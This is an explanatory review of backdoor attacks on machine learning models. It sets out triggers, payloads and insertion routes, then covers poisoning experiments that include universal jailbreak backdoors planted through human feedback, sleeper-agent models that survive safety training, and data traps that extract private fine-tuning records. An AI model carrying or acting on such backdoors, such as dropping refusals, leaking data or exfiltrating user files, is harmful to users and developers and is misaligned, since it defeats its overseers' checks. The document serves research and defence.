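# Backdoor attacks on machine learning models: what attackers want from them and how they are detected

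## What a backdoor is, what attackers use it for, and how tests measure it

A backdoor in a machine learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only when an input meets a secret condition. The part of the input that meets the condition is the trigger, such as a phrase in a prompt, a patch in a photograph or a pair of sunglasses on a face. The payload is what the model does when the trigger is present, such as giving a wrong label, producing nonsense or revealing somebody's confidential instructions. Without the trigger, the model works about as well as any other, so its owner has no reason to suspect it. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans".

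*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, traces modern work on backdoors to BadNets, a 2017 experiment in which a small patch in a picture made an image classifier output a label of the attacker's choice. A backdoor in a classifier can only make it pick a wrong label from a fixed list. Language models have since given attackers many more options, because a backdoor can corrupt the text, code or commands they write.

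### The two-branch formula

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study of language models, write the definition as a rule with two branches. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $T$ the trigger. Then

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

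where $p^b$ is the baseline distribution, the model's normal behaviour, and $p^t$ is the target distribution that the attacker wants. Both are distributions because a language model samples its answer from many possible ones, so a payload can be tight or loose. In one of the study's two tasks the target is a single fixed sentence. In the other it is computer code with security flaws, which can take endless forms.

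The lower branch explains why ordinary testing misses backdoors. A test set without the trigger samples only from $p^b$, however large it is. Guessing the trigger does not help much either. Modern language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a five-token trigger is one of more than $10^{22}$ possible sequences.

The condition $T \in x$ is an idealisation. In real models, part of a trigger can be enough to produce the payload, and the chance rises as the input gets closer to the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues kept only some of a trigger's tokens, chosen at random, and counted how often the payload still appeared. In a very small model, with 270 million weights, a single token produced it about half the time. An 8-billion-weight Llama model often produced it once three or more tokens were present, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set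 off with fragments. They saw no clear pattern by model size. A defender can therefore expose a backdoor with a partial guess at the trigger, but honest users can also set one off by accident.

### What a backdoor is not

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered to make a model give a wrong output. The attacker searches for a weakness that training left in the model, without tampering with the model itself. With a backdoor, the attacker creates the weakness beforehand, and one trigger can then work on almost any input. Some attacks on image models combine the two, needing both a poisoned model and a specially computed change to the input.

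Jailbreaks are prompts that users write to get around the restrictions on a model's output, and they also exploit a model as its developer left it. They are confused with backdoors because "comply with harmful requests" is a common backdoor payload. A trigger phrase with that payload acts as a universal jailbreak, but it works because an attacker built that response into the model.

Accidental memorisation is harder to distinguish from a backdoor by looking at outputs. Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training data, and a particular opening line can produce a particular continuation, much as a trigger would, although no one planted the link. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce the attacker's training examples more readily than clean ones, and they used this finding to build a detector.

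Data poisoning, the malicious alteration of training data, does not always produce a backdoor. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted three backdoors and, for comparison, one change with no trigger, which made models prefer one product to another or state a false fact. That bias reaches every user who asks about the topic, so a tester who thinks of the topic can find it by asking, which a trigger would prevent.

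### What attackers want

Security engineers usually sort attacks by the property they break: integrity (the system gives the output it should), availability (people can use it) or privacy. For generative models, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse, which means getting around limits the owner has set. Their index lists backdoor poisoning under integrity for predictive models, which classify or forecast, and under both integrity and privacy for generative ones. It doesn't list backdoors under availability for either type, but researchers have built backdoors meant only to make a model useless. These fit only under the index's general entry for data poisoning, so a defender who used the index as a list of payloads to test would miss them.

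The oldest aim of a backdoor is to make the model produce an output the attacker has chosen. This can get the attacker past a check, such as a malware filter or a face recognition system, or lead someone to rely on a false answer. *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists the forms this takes in language models: a wrong classification, compliance where the model should refuse, a factual error, an irrelevant answer, or following an instruction other than the user's. To get the chosen output, the attacker has to get the trigger into an input. Vassilev and colleagues note that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data. Someone who wants forbidden help from a chatbot types the trigger themselves, whereas an attack aimed at other people may depend on an honest user entering it by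 accident. The attacker does not need to read the model's weights and may not need to see the output.

The second aim is to make the model useless. Zhang and colleagues trained models to answer with gibberish when the trigger appeared. They suggest that a publisher could put the trigger on its web pages so that a chatbot that retrieved them could produce nothing meaningful from its copyrighted text. The attacker needs no access to the model, only a document that will end up in its input. Poisoning that degrades a model on all inputs shows up in routine performance figures, but this kind doesn't because the model fails only when the trigger is present.

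Li and colleagues describe a milder backdoor that raises the user's costs. It makes a summarising model return a fluent, faithful summary that is much longer than the user asked for, and the user pays for every extra token. With 2% of the requests for brevity poisoned in the training data, triggered answers grew to between 6.2 and 7.3 times their normal length on a set of legal cases and 1.6 to 2.3 times on news articles. In one version, the trigger was an ordinary request for a brief summary, and synonyms of the trigger also worked. The attacker gains nothing directly unless they also sell the tokens, but the attack shows that a payload can do damage even when every individual answer looks good.

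The third aim is to steal private data, which attackers can do in two ways. The first is to extract whatever is in the model's input when someone uses it. Zhang and colleagues' second backdoor makes the model repeat its prompt, including instructions that the application's developer meant to keep secret, and the attacker only has to send queries and read the replies. The second is to steal data that a victim later uses to train the model. The attacker publishes a general-purpose model, the victim fine-tunes it (trains it further) on, say, medical records, and the corrupted starting weights make those records easier to recover. Some designs do this with "data traps" in the weights. This second attack is a privacy backdoor in the strict sense, and it fits the two-branch formula only loosely because the planted weights take effect partly during the victim's training.

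A privacy backdoor may let the attacker recover training records or only infer membership, meaning whether a particular record was in the training set. Membership inference alone can do serious harm. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of a study of patients with a rare disease, where presence in the data reveals the diagnosis. The simplest test for membership compares the model's error on the record with a threshold, since training lowers the error on the examples it uses. In either case, the attacker must access the model again after the victim has fine-tuned it, by querying it if the victim offers it as a service or by reading the weights if the victim publishes them.

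The fourth aim concerns agents, which are models that take actions through tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. A backdoored agent can use its user's permissions to send the user's files to a stranger or run a command the user never requested. Collecting the stolen data is easier than in the other cases because the attacker may never query the model. The trigger can be on a web page that the agent reads during a task, and the data can leave through the agent's own outgoing requests. The NIST index has privacy entries for leaks from user interactions and for compromised connected resources, both separate from backdoor poisoning, but a single backdoored agent could belong under all three.

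### How a backdoor gets in

In data poisoning, the attacker plants examples in the training data and the victim trains the model. *Dirty-label* poisoning gives the examples false labels. *Clean-label* poisoning keeps the labels correct, so a person checking them will find nothing wrong, but it usually needs more examples. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, lists several ways to attack a language model, including through pre-training on web text, instruction tuning, training on human feedback and even examples placed in the prompt. Web text is the most exposed. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker who timed the edits well could alter 6.5% of English Wikipedia before a snapshot.

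The number of poisoned documents needed for a backdoor may depend little on model size. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch. They found that 250 poisoned documents were enough for a gibberish backdoor at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data. One hundred documents were not enough. For the 13-billion model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Zhang and colleagues had set the amount of poison as a share of the training data, using 0.1% for most of their attacks and as little as 0.001% for gibberish. If attacks required a fixed share, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. It is not known whether the count stays constant for models much larger than 13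 billion weights. Gibberish is also an easy payload to learn, so the result may not hold for other payloads. In smaller experiments with other payloads, however, Souly's team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data.

An attacker who controls the training run can do far more. Someone who trains a model and uploads it to a public repository, or trains one for a paying client, chooses the data, the code and the structure of the network, and can confirm that the backdoor works before anyone else sees the model. Experiments on "sleeper agents", language models trained to behave well until a trigger appears, assume this kind of access. After release, the attacker has no say in what the recipient does to the model, a limit that *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) states explicitly in its threat model.

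Direct editing changes the weights of a finished model without any training. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes altered model files and hardware attacks, some of which switch on a backdoor by flipping a single bit in memory. Such edits may leave no trace in the training data, in which case a defender who inspects only the dataset will miss the backdoor.

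These routes are not exhaustive. *BadTemplate* (2026) describes a backdoor in the chat template, the text that software wraps around a user's message before the model reads it. The attacker touches neither the data nor the weights, and a scanner that examined only the weights would be looking at an honest model. (Ordinary malware in a model file is a separate problem, since it attacks the computer that loads the file.)

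The attack route and the defender's access determine what the defender can inspect. *White-box* access means being able to read a model's weights and internal values, while *black-box* access means only being able to send queries and read the answers. A company that downloads an open model has white-box access but usually no training data, while a customer of a hosted service has neither. The terms also apply to attackers. In the NIST taxonomy, a white-box attacker knows the whole system, and the definition includes adaptive attackers, who know which defence is in use and design the attack around it.

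### How tests measure it

In a hypothetical test, a tester gives a language model with a known backdoor 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger and 1,000 clean prompts that do not. The model produces the payload on 930 of the triggered prompts, so the *attack success rate* is 93%. It also produces the payload on 4 of the clean prompts, a *false trigger rate* of 0.4%. It answers 870 of the clean prompts correctly, so its *clean accuracy* is 87%.

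These figures mean little without a control, a model trained in the same way on unpoisoned data. If the control answers 880 clean prompts correctly, the backdoor has lowered accuracy by one percentage point, too little for most owners to notice. If the control shows the payload on 20 of the triggered prompts, the phrase by itself accounts for some of the 93%. Li and colleagues ran such a control and found that synonyms for their brevity trigger lengthened the answers of clean models too, though by much less than those of backdoored models. In tests of image classifiers, when the payload is the label "cat", pictures that really show cats will also count as successes unless the tester leaves them out.

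Papers also define these terms differently. Abbasi and colleagues define clean accuracy as the share of clean inputs that the model gets right. Souly and colleagues, who test a backdoor that switches the model from English to German, define it as the share of clean prompts on which the switch does not happen. By that definition the model above scores 99.6%, not 87%. They also measure *near-trigger accuracy*, the share of prompts with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model behaves normally. This is the better test of how precisely the backdoor responds to its trigger. A low false trigger rate on random prompts is weak evidence of that precision. Even zero false triggers in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 false triggers a day for a service that handles a million prompts a day.

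Many payloads can succeed partially, so researchers have to decide what counts as success. Zhang and colleagues count an answer as gibberish when its *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable another language model finds the text, exceeds 100. Souly and colleagues look for an increase of more than 50 over the same model's text without the trigger. For stolen prompts, Zhang and colleagues measure the proportion of the prompt that the model reveals and take the best of ten attempts, because an attacker can try again. Success rates from different studies are therefore seldom directly comparable.

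A detector's *true positive rate* is the share of backdoored models, or triggered inputs, that it catches, and its *false positive rate* is the share of clean ones that it wrongly flags. When backdoors are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and a scanner wrongly flags 5% of clean models, it will raise about 50 false alarms for each real case, even if it catches every backdoor.

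The value of such figures depends on how researchers obtained them. Researchers who plant the backdoors themselves know the right answers and can measure everything above, but they also choose the triggers and can easily build a detector that suits their own attacks. A blind test, in which the detector's builders do not know which models have backdoors, removes that advantage, though the results are still limited by the organisers' choice of backdoors. Proofs cover every attack that satisfies their assumptions, including attacks nobody has tried, but no others. Only observation of deployed models can establish what attackers have actually done, and it misses any backdoors that nobody has found.

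## Experiments that make a model give a chosen output

Researchers first planted backdoors in image classifiers, where the payload can be checked easily by seeing whether the model gives the attacker's label. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a user who pays someone else to train a network. The user chooses the network's structure, tests the finished model on pictures the trainer has never seen, and accepts it if the accuracy is high enough. Because the structure is fixed, a dishonest trainer can't add a separate trigger detector and has to find weights that make the network both classify ordinary pictures accurately and respond to the trigger. The researchers found such weights by adding copies of training pictures with a trigger and a false label to the training set, then training much as usual.

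### Digits and traffic signs

Their simplest trigger was a single bright pixel in the corner of a picture of a handwritten digit. They tried all 90 ways of making the model read one digit as another. The error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the model failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered pictures. In a harder version, the model had to read every triggered digit as the next one up, and it did so more than 99% of the time. The chosen output in this version depends on the digit, so the model has to recognise the digit correctly first. The attack still worked when poisoned pictures made up only 10% of the training data. That is a large share by later standards, but a trainer who controls all the data has little reason to use fewer poisoned pictures.

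In a more realistic experiment, Gu and colleagues used 8,612 pictures of American stop, speed limit and warning signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the models labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of stop signs with a trigger as speed limit signs. On images without a trigger, their average accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without a backdoor.

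The averages hide some loss of accuracy. The model with the bomb trigger classified 76.3% of clean speed-limit signs correctly, compared with 88.3% for the model without a backdoor. A buyer who could compare the two models class by class might have become suspicious. The researchers also photographed a real stop sign near their office with a Post-it note stuck to it, and a backdoored model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. One photograph shows that a physical trigger can work, but not how reliably.

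Another version of the attack made the model give a random wrong label, which is closer to sabotage than to a chosen output. Its accuracy on signs with the trigger sticker fell to 1.3%. A model without the backdoor got 82.0% of the same signs right, so the stickers themselves explain only a small part of the drop.

The last experiment tested whether the backdoor would survive if an unsuspecting user downloaded the American model and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs, which come in five classes. The retrained model correctly classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs and 61.6% of those with the trigger. A model retrained the same way from an original without the backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger therefore lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points in the model with the backdoored original and by 2.5 points in the other.

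Gu and colleagues had noticed three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present, and the same neurons responded to it in the Swedish model. When they amplified those neurons twentyfold before release, accuracy on triggered signs dropped to 45.1%. The average loss of 25% in the paper's abstract comes from this strengthened version, which also lowered accuracy on clean signs to 68.3%. The test was fairly favorable to the attacker because the user left the earlier layers, which contained these neurons, unchanged. The surviving backdoor also lowered accuracy in general rather than making the model output a particular label.

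### Five photographs among 600,000

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) considers a much less powerful attacker, an insider who can slip a few pictures into the training set of a face recognition system but doesn't know the model and can't see the other data. The attacker wants the system to recognise them as somebody else, such as an employee who can open more doors.

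The training data contained about 600,000 pictures of 1,283 people. Five poisoned pictures were enough for a 100% attack success rate in all ten repetitions, and clean accuracy stayed within about a third of a percentage point of the 97.83% achieved by a model trained without them. So few were enough partly because the trigger was one particular photograph and the test inputs were the same photograph with slight random noise, so the model had to memorise very little. The dataset also averaged fewer than 500 pictures per person, so five made up roughly 1% of the pictures labelled with the target's name.

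A trigger that works on any face requires more poisoned pictures. With purple sunglasses pasted digitally onto faces, 57 poisoned pictures gave a success rate of about 90%. The number needed also depends on what the trigger looks like. When the researchers made the glasses faint in the training pictures so that people would not notice them, 57 pictures were still enough for large purple sunglasses, but with large black-framed reading glasses the attack succeeded only 7.25% of the time. The reading glasses needed about ten times as many poisoned pictures, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

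Chen and colleagues then photographed five friends from five angles, wearing each of two real pairs of glasses. To test each person, they trained the system on photographs of the other four, along with digitally edited pictures. With sunglasses, two of the five people fooled the system from every angle after 40 poisoned pictures, but the other three did not even after 200. With reading glasses, all five fooled it from at least one angle after 80. Five photographs per person is a very small sample, but success from one angle may be enough for an intruder at a door, who can turn their head and try again.

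The researchers also tried three defences, and all failed. Counting the pictures under each name revealed nothing because the counts already varied widely in the honest data. Discarding the 5% of pictures that differed most from the average picture removed none of the poisoned ones. Starting from a network already trained on clean faces, and retraining only its last layer, made some triggers harder to plant and others easier. The sunglasses now needed 230 poisoned pictures to work more than 90% of the time, while a pattern of random noise worked almost perfectly with 11.

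### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

In both of these studies, the poisoned pictures had false labels, which a defender can look for. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, showed that finding such labels can take little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted pictures and used it to rank 50,000 others, 100 of them poisoned, by how badly each fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 worst matches were poisoned, and a person looking at them could see that the labels were wrong. Removing those 20 might not stop the attack, but finding them would reveal that somebody had tampered with the data.

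An attacker can get past this check by putting the trigger only on pictures that really belong to the target class. If the target is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger to the corner of real bird pictures and leaves the labels alone. Turner and colleagues found that this hardly works. Even at a poisoning rate of 25%, the attack had a success rate above 50% for only one class. The model can already recognise a bird by its wings and beak, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger.

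An attacker can plant a backdoor without mislabelling any pictures by making the poisoned ones harder for a model to recognise while keeping them recognisable to people. The model then relies on the trigger because it is the easiest clue left. Researchers altered the pictures either with an image generator or with small changes computed to confuse another classifier, and both methods produced working backdoors. Because every label is correct, a defender has to examine the pictures themselves or look for the backdoor in the trained model.

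Besides needing more poisoned data, clean-label attacks generally succeed less often, according to *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024). However, *Narcissus* (2022) describes one that needs to poison only 0.05% of the training set, or 25 pictures out of 50,000. The attacker only has to know what typical examples of the target class look like, whereas earlier clean-label attacks required knowing the whole training set. This result removed one of the main reasons to consider clean-label attacks impractical.

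Later attacks on image models use other triggers besides stickers. In their survey, Abbasi and colleagues describe triggers that look like natural reflections, that slightly warp the whole picture, or that a separate program generates anew for each input. Some attacks make an object detector miss an object. Others corrupt a general-purpose image model so that classifiers built on it inherit the backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues judge that many older tools for cleaning data or reconstructing triggers work well against a patch reused on every picture but poorly when the trigger changes with each input or the attacker edits the weights directly. A backdoor detector's score against *BadNets*-style patches is therefore a poor guide to its performance against newer attacks. They also note that physical triggers are still sensitive to placement, viewpoint and picture quality, as they were for Chen's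 five friends.

### A trigger that switches off refusals

In a language model, the chosen output can be a kind of behaviour instead of one answer. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, tried to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request. Their attack targets reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training models to be helpful and to refuse dangerous requests. People mark the better answer in each pair, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Training on a large set of prompts then pushes the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

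The attacker is one of the people who compare the model's answers. They write harmful requests that contain the trigger and mark the more harmful answer as the better one. If the attack works, the reward model learns to prefer harmful answers when the trigger is present, and the language model learns to give them.

Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic and training Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The reward model was easy to corrupt. Without poison, the smaller reward model scored the safer answer higher in about 73% of test pairs. After they poisoned 212 comparisons (0.5%), it did so in 42.5% of pairs with the trigger and 74.5% without it. At 5% poison, the rate with the trigger fell to 28.2%. Six other triggers, one of them a single token long, had similar effects.

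Getting the backdoor into the language model was much harder. A trigger that worked on all kinds of harmful request appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, roughly 2,100 in this dataset. Model size made no difference. An attack restricted to requests about murder worked with 3%, but it carried over poorly to other subjects. The attack is difficult because the attacker controls so little at this stage. In ordinary fine-tuning, a poisoned example contains the answer the attacker wants the model to learn. In RLHF, the model writes its own answers and the reward model grades them, so the attacker supplies only the prompts and has to rely on the corrupted grades to train the model to give harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is robust to false comparisons because honest annotators disagree so often.

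They doubt that a real attacker could control 5% of the data, and their setup favored the attacker in other ways. Nobody checked the comparisons for sabotage, both stages of training used the same prompts, and the person who wrote each prompt also judged the answers. A developer could easily give those two jobs to different people. Filtering out harmful prompts would not help, because data for teaching refusals deliberately includes many of them.

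The way the researchers measured success also limits the result. They used an unpoisoned reward model to score answers to 224 prompts, with and without the trigger. The scores show that the trigger made answers more harmful on average, but not what share of requests the model complied with. As a necessary control, the researchers also added the trigger to prompts for an unpoisoned model, which changed nothing.

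### Why a count matters more than a percentage

Rando and Tramèr, like most researchers before them, measured how much an attacker must poison as a share of the data. Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish experiment appeared in the previous section, tested whether the share is the right measure. They trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens of text per weight, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount. For each setup, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random points in training. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in all.

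With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's text by more than 200 at every model size, far above the success threshold of 50. The backdoors also began working at similar points in training, after the models had been trained on similar numbers of poisoned documents.

In the experiment, 250 poisoned documents, averaging 1,680 tokens each, were enough to backdoor both the 600-million-weight model and the 13-billion one. If the attack had needed 0.1% of the training text instead, the attacker would have had to plant about 7,000 such documents for the smaller model and about 155,000 for the larger. Developers of larger models also collect text from more places, so an attacker has more chances to insert the same 250 documents. Souly's team concludes that poisoning gets easier as models grow. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because the researchers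 put the documents straight into the training set and didn't test how many an attacker would have to publish to get 250 past a developer's filters.

Souly and colleagues chose the gibberish payload partly for convenience. A model fresh from pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from raw text, has not yet learned to refuse anything, so a trigger has no refusals to switch off. Researchers who plant a backdoor against refusals during pre-training have to put the model through safety training before they can tell whether it worked. Gibberish and a sudden change of language, the other payload Souly and colleagues used in pre-training, are abnormal at every stage, so researchers can test for them without that step.

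For the language change, the researchers took a half-trained version of Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion weights, and continued its training on data that was between 0.1% and 5% poisoned. The trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. For a given number of poisoned examples, the attack succeeded about equally often whatever share of the data they made up. It needed more poisoned examples when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each adjustment of its weights. They suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

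They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, including on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a commercial model that they could train only through OpenAI's public service. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, the switch to German passed an 80% success rate at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. They fitted a formula to these runs, in which $\beta$ is the number of poisoned examples and $n$ the total:

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

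Solving it for the number of poisoned examples needed to reach a success rate $s$ gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{\ln(n/2)}{\ln(1/s)}\right)}{\ln(1/0.9)}$$

The formula depends on dataset size only through the logarithm of a logarithm, which grows extremely slowly. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises $\beta$ by about five, whatever success rate the attacker wants. The formula is only a rough guide to the shape of the relationship. A program found it by searching through simple expressions, and the researchers warn that other expressions would fit nearly as well. With its rounded coefficients, the formula also predicts 80% success at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, fewer than the real runs needed.

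The number of poisoned examples an attacker needs also depends on the victim's learning rate, which sets how far each example moves the weights. When the team varied this rate, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90, with lower rates requiring more examples.

Rando and Tramèr had drawn the opposite conclusion from their feedback data. Their attack worked less well with two passes through data with 3% poison than with one pass at 5%, even though the model saw more poisoned prompts in total. They took this as a sign that the share of poisoned prompts matters more than the number. But the second pass only repeated prompts the model had already seen, and unlike Souly's experiments, the comparison did not hold the amount of poison fixed while adding clean data. The evidence that an attack needs a near-constant number of poisoned examples is strong for pre-training and ordinary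 fine-tuning, but the question remains open for RLHF.

### Refusals again, with the answers supplied

Souly and colleagues also used ordinary fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that turns off refusals, and their results show that this is much easier when the attacker can write the answers. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-weight model that already refused harmful requests, on a mixture of ordinary instructions, harmful questions with refusals, and harmful questions with the trigger and a compliant answer. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. It complied with none that lacked the trigger, and it behaved correctly 93% of the time when given a similar but wrong trigger. Again, increasing the clean data a hundredfold made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

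The backdoored model got worse at other tasks, but most of the damage came from the fine-tuning itself. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%, and it refused 39% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. A control model fine-tuned without poisoned data fell further on the science questions, to 50%, and refused 29% of the harmless ones. An owner who noticed the damage could therefore have attributed it to ordinary fine-tuning.

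These results seem to conflict with one of Rando and Tramèr's findings. When they used only supervised training on their poisoned conversations, without the reinforcement learning stage, the trigger did not work on new prompts and subjects. They concluded that RLHF made the backdoor universal. Souly's models also had only supervised training, but their trigger worked on questions held back from training. The studies differ in their starting models, their data and their way of judging answers, and no experiment has isolated which of these differences matters. A refusal backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning may therefore work on subjects outside the poisoned examples.

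### Whether the backdoor survives later training

Developers usually train a model a lot more between pre-training and release, so a backdoor planted in pre-training has to survive that further training. Souly and colleagues found that training on clean text weakens the backdoor slowly. They trained their German-switching models for at least 1,700 more steps without poison, and the success rate fell at a pace that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier data. In Llama, a refusal backdoor planted at the start of fine-tuning had almost disappeared after 100,000 clean examples.

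Training aimed at the payload worked much faster. To imitate safety training, the researchers wrote examples in which a user asks a question in German and the model answers in English. A hundred of these cut the attack's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and somewhat more training brought Pythia's close to zero. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger. But the researchers knew that the payload was German, and a developer who didn't know this would have had no reason to write such examples.

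Refusal backdoors are a more hopeful case because safety training already targets harmful compliance, whether or not anyone suspects a backdoor. This may explain why most refusal backdoors in Zhang and colleagues' pre-training experiments disappeared during standard later training, while gibberish ones persisted. Developers have little reason to train models not to produce gibberish after an odd phrase.

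However, according to Souly and colleagues, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) found that two backdoors in a Claude model survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models and in those that reasoned in hidden text before answering. One backdoor produced a fixed hostile phrase, and the other put security flaws into code. Hubinger and colleagues added these backdoors during fine-tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues added theirs during pre-training but used models of at most 7 billion weights. Souly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack, from poisoned web text to a finished assistant.

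### One answer or many

The payloads in these experiments range from very narrow to very broad, which affects both the attacker and the tester. The narrowest is a wrong class, which anyone can recognise, and a defender can check each label on a short list of possible targets. A fixed phrase is nearly as easy to recognise, since a text search will find it. Gibberish has endless forms but is obvious to any reader, so a victim will notice it the first time the trigger appears, though perhaps without knowing the cause.

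Compliance with harmful requests is the broadest payload here and the hardest to score, because scorers can't search for a single text and must decide whether each answer actually helps with the request. Souly and colleagues used GPT-4o, another language model, as the judge, and Rando and Tramèr used a reward model, so their results also include those judges' errors. The problem is worse with insecure code, because a flawed program can look competent to the person who asked for it.

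Broad payloads may need more poisoned data than narrow ones. In the feedback experiment, a payload covering all harmful requests needed 5% poisoned data, compared with 3% for one subject. Other studies with different payloads can't be compared this way because they also used different models, triggers and stages of training. Souly's team leaves the question of whether complex behaviour needs more poisoned data to future work. It is not known, for example, whether it would be much harder to plant a backdoor that makes an agent behave normally for weeks and then take a harmful action in one particular situation.

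All of these experiments also depend on the researchers knowing the trigger. Without it, a tester can't measure an attack success rate. Near-trigger tests need it too, as does Chen and colleagues' finding that the wrong glasses never set off the backdoor, because somebody has to know the right trigger to choose a wrong one. The experiments show that a person with a certain kind of access can plant a certain backdoor, and how much poison it takes, but not how often anyone does so in practice or whether real attackers would choose similar triggers.

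Knowing the trigger also makes removal look easier to confirm. Souly's team can report that a success rate has fallen to almost zero because they tested the model with the right phrase. If an owner who doesn't know the trigger tries a thousand phrases on a suspect model and sees nothing unusual, the model may be clean, it may have been repaired, or its trigger may not have been among the thousand.

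## Experiments that extract private fine-tuning data

In these experiments, the publisher of a tampered model tries to recover the private records on which a company has since fine-tuned it. (Stealing what users type into a working agent, as in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), is a separate attack.)

The company may believe that training on its own computers keeps its data private, because it never sends the data to anyone. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) calls this a common misperception and lists what regulators have found in such data. In 2021, South Korea's privacy regulator found that the company ScatterLab had used private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2024, the same regulator found national ID and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers. In 2026, Canadian regulators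 found sensitive information in conversations used to fine-tune GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite filtering and human review. Although these findings don't concern theft, they show what a thief could get.

The idea goes back to 2017, when Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov showed that an attacker who tampers with training code can make a model leak its training data. Later work studied federated learning, in which many parties train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a central server. A malicious server can design the model so that each update reveals training examples. Someone who only publishes a model has a harder job, because they see none of the thousands of updates between the release and the end of the victim's training. An ordinary backdoor is not much use for this purpose, so the attacker has to design the model to leak data. *Do Backdoors Assist Membership Inference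 Attacks?* (2023) found that backdoors affected membership inference less than other kinds of poisoning did.

### How a data trap stores a record

In *Privacy Backdoors*, Feng and Tramèr (2024) hide "data traps" in a model's weights. Each trap is a single unit that copies one training example into its weights and then switches off. The attacker later reads the example from the fine-tuned weights, so this version of the attack needs white-box access.

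The unit computes

$$h = \max(0,\; w \cdot x + b)$$

where $x$ is the input as a list of numbers, such as pixel values, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, and $b$ is one more adjustable number, the bias. The attacker sets $b$ so that the output is zero for almost every input. While the output is zero, training leaves the unit's weights alone.

Suppose that one private input $\hat{x}$ makes the unit fire. Let $L$ be the loss, the model's error on its training examples, and let $g = \partial L / \partial h$ be the rate at which the loss rises with the unit's output. Raising the bias by one raises $h$ by one, while raising a weight by one raises $h$ by the matching number in $\hat{x}$. The gradients, which tell training how to adjust each value, are therefore

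$$\nabla_w L = g\,\hat{x}, \qquad \nabla_b L = g$$

The weight gradient is the private input multiplied by a single number, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore recovers the input, $\hat{x}$.

The attacker never sees the gradients, but plain gradient descent changes each value by its gradient times $-\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The attacker chose the starting values and can subtract them from the final ones:

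$$\frac{w_{\text{after}} - w_{\text{before}}}{b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}}} = \frac{-\eta g\,\hat{x}}{-\eta g} = \hat{x}$$

For example, if a picture has two pixels with brightness 0.2 and 0.9, and $g = 5$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the two weights fall by 0.1 and 0.45 and the bias falls by 0.5. Dividing each weight's change by the bias's change recovers the brightness values, 0.2 and 0.9.

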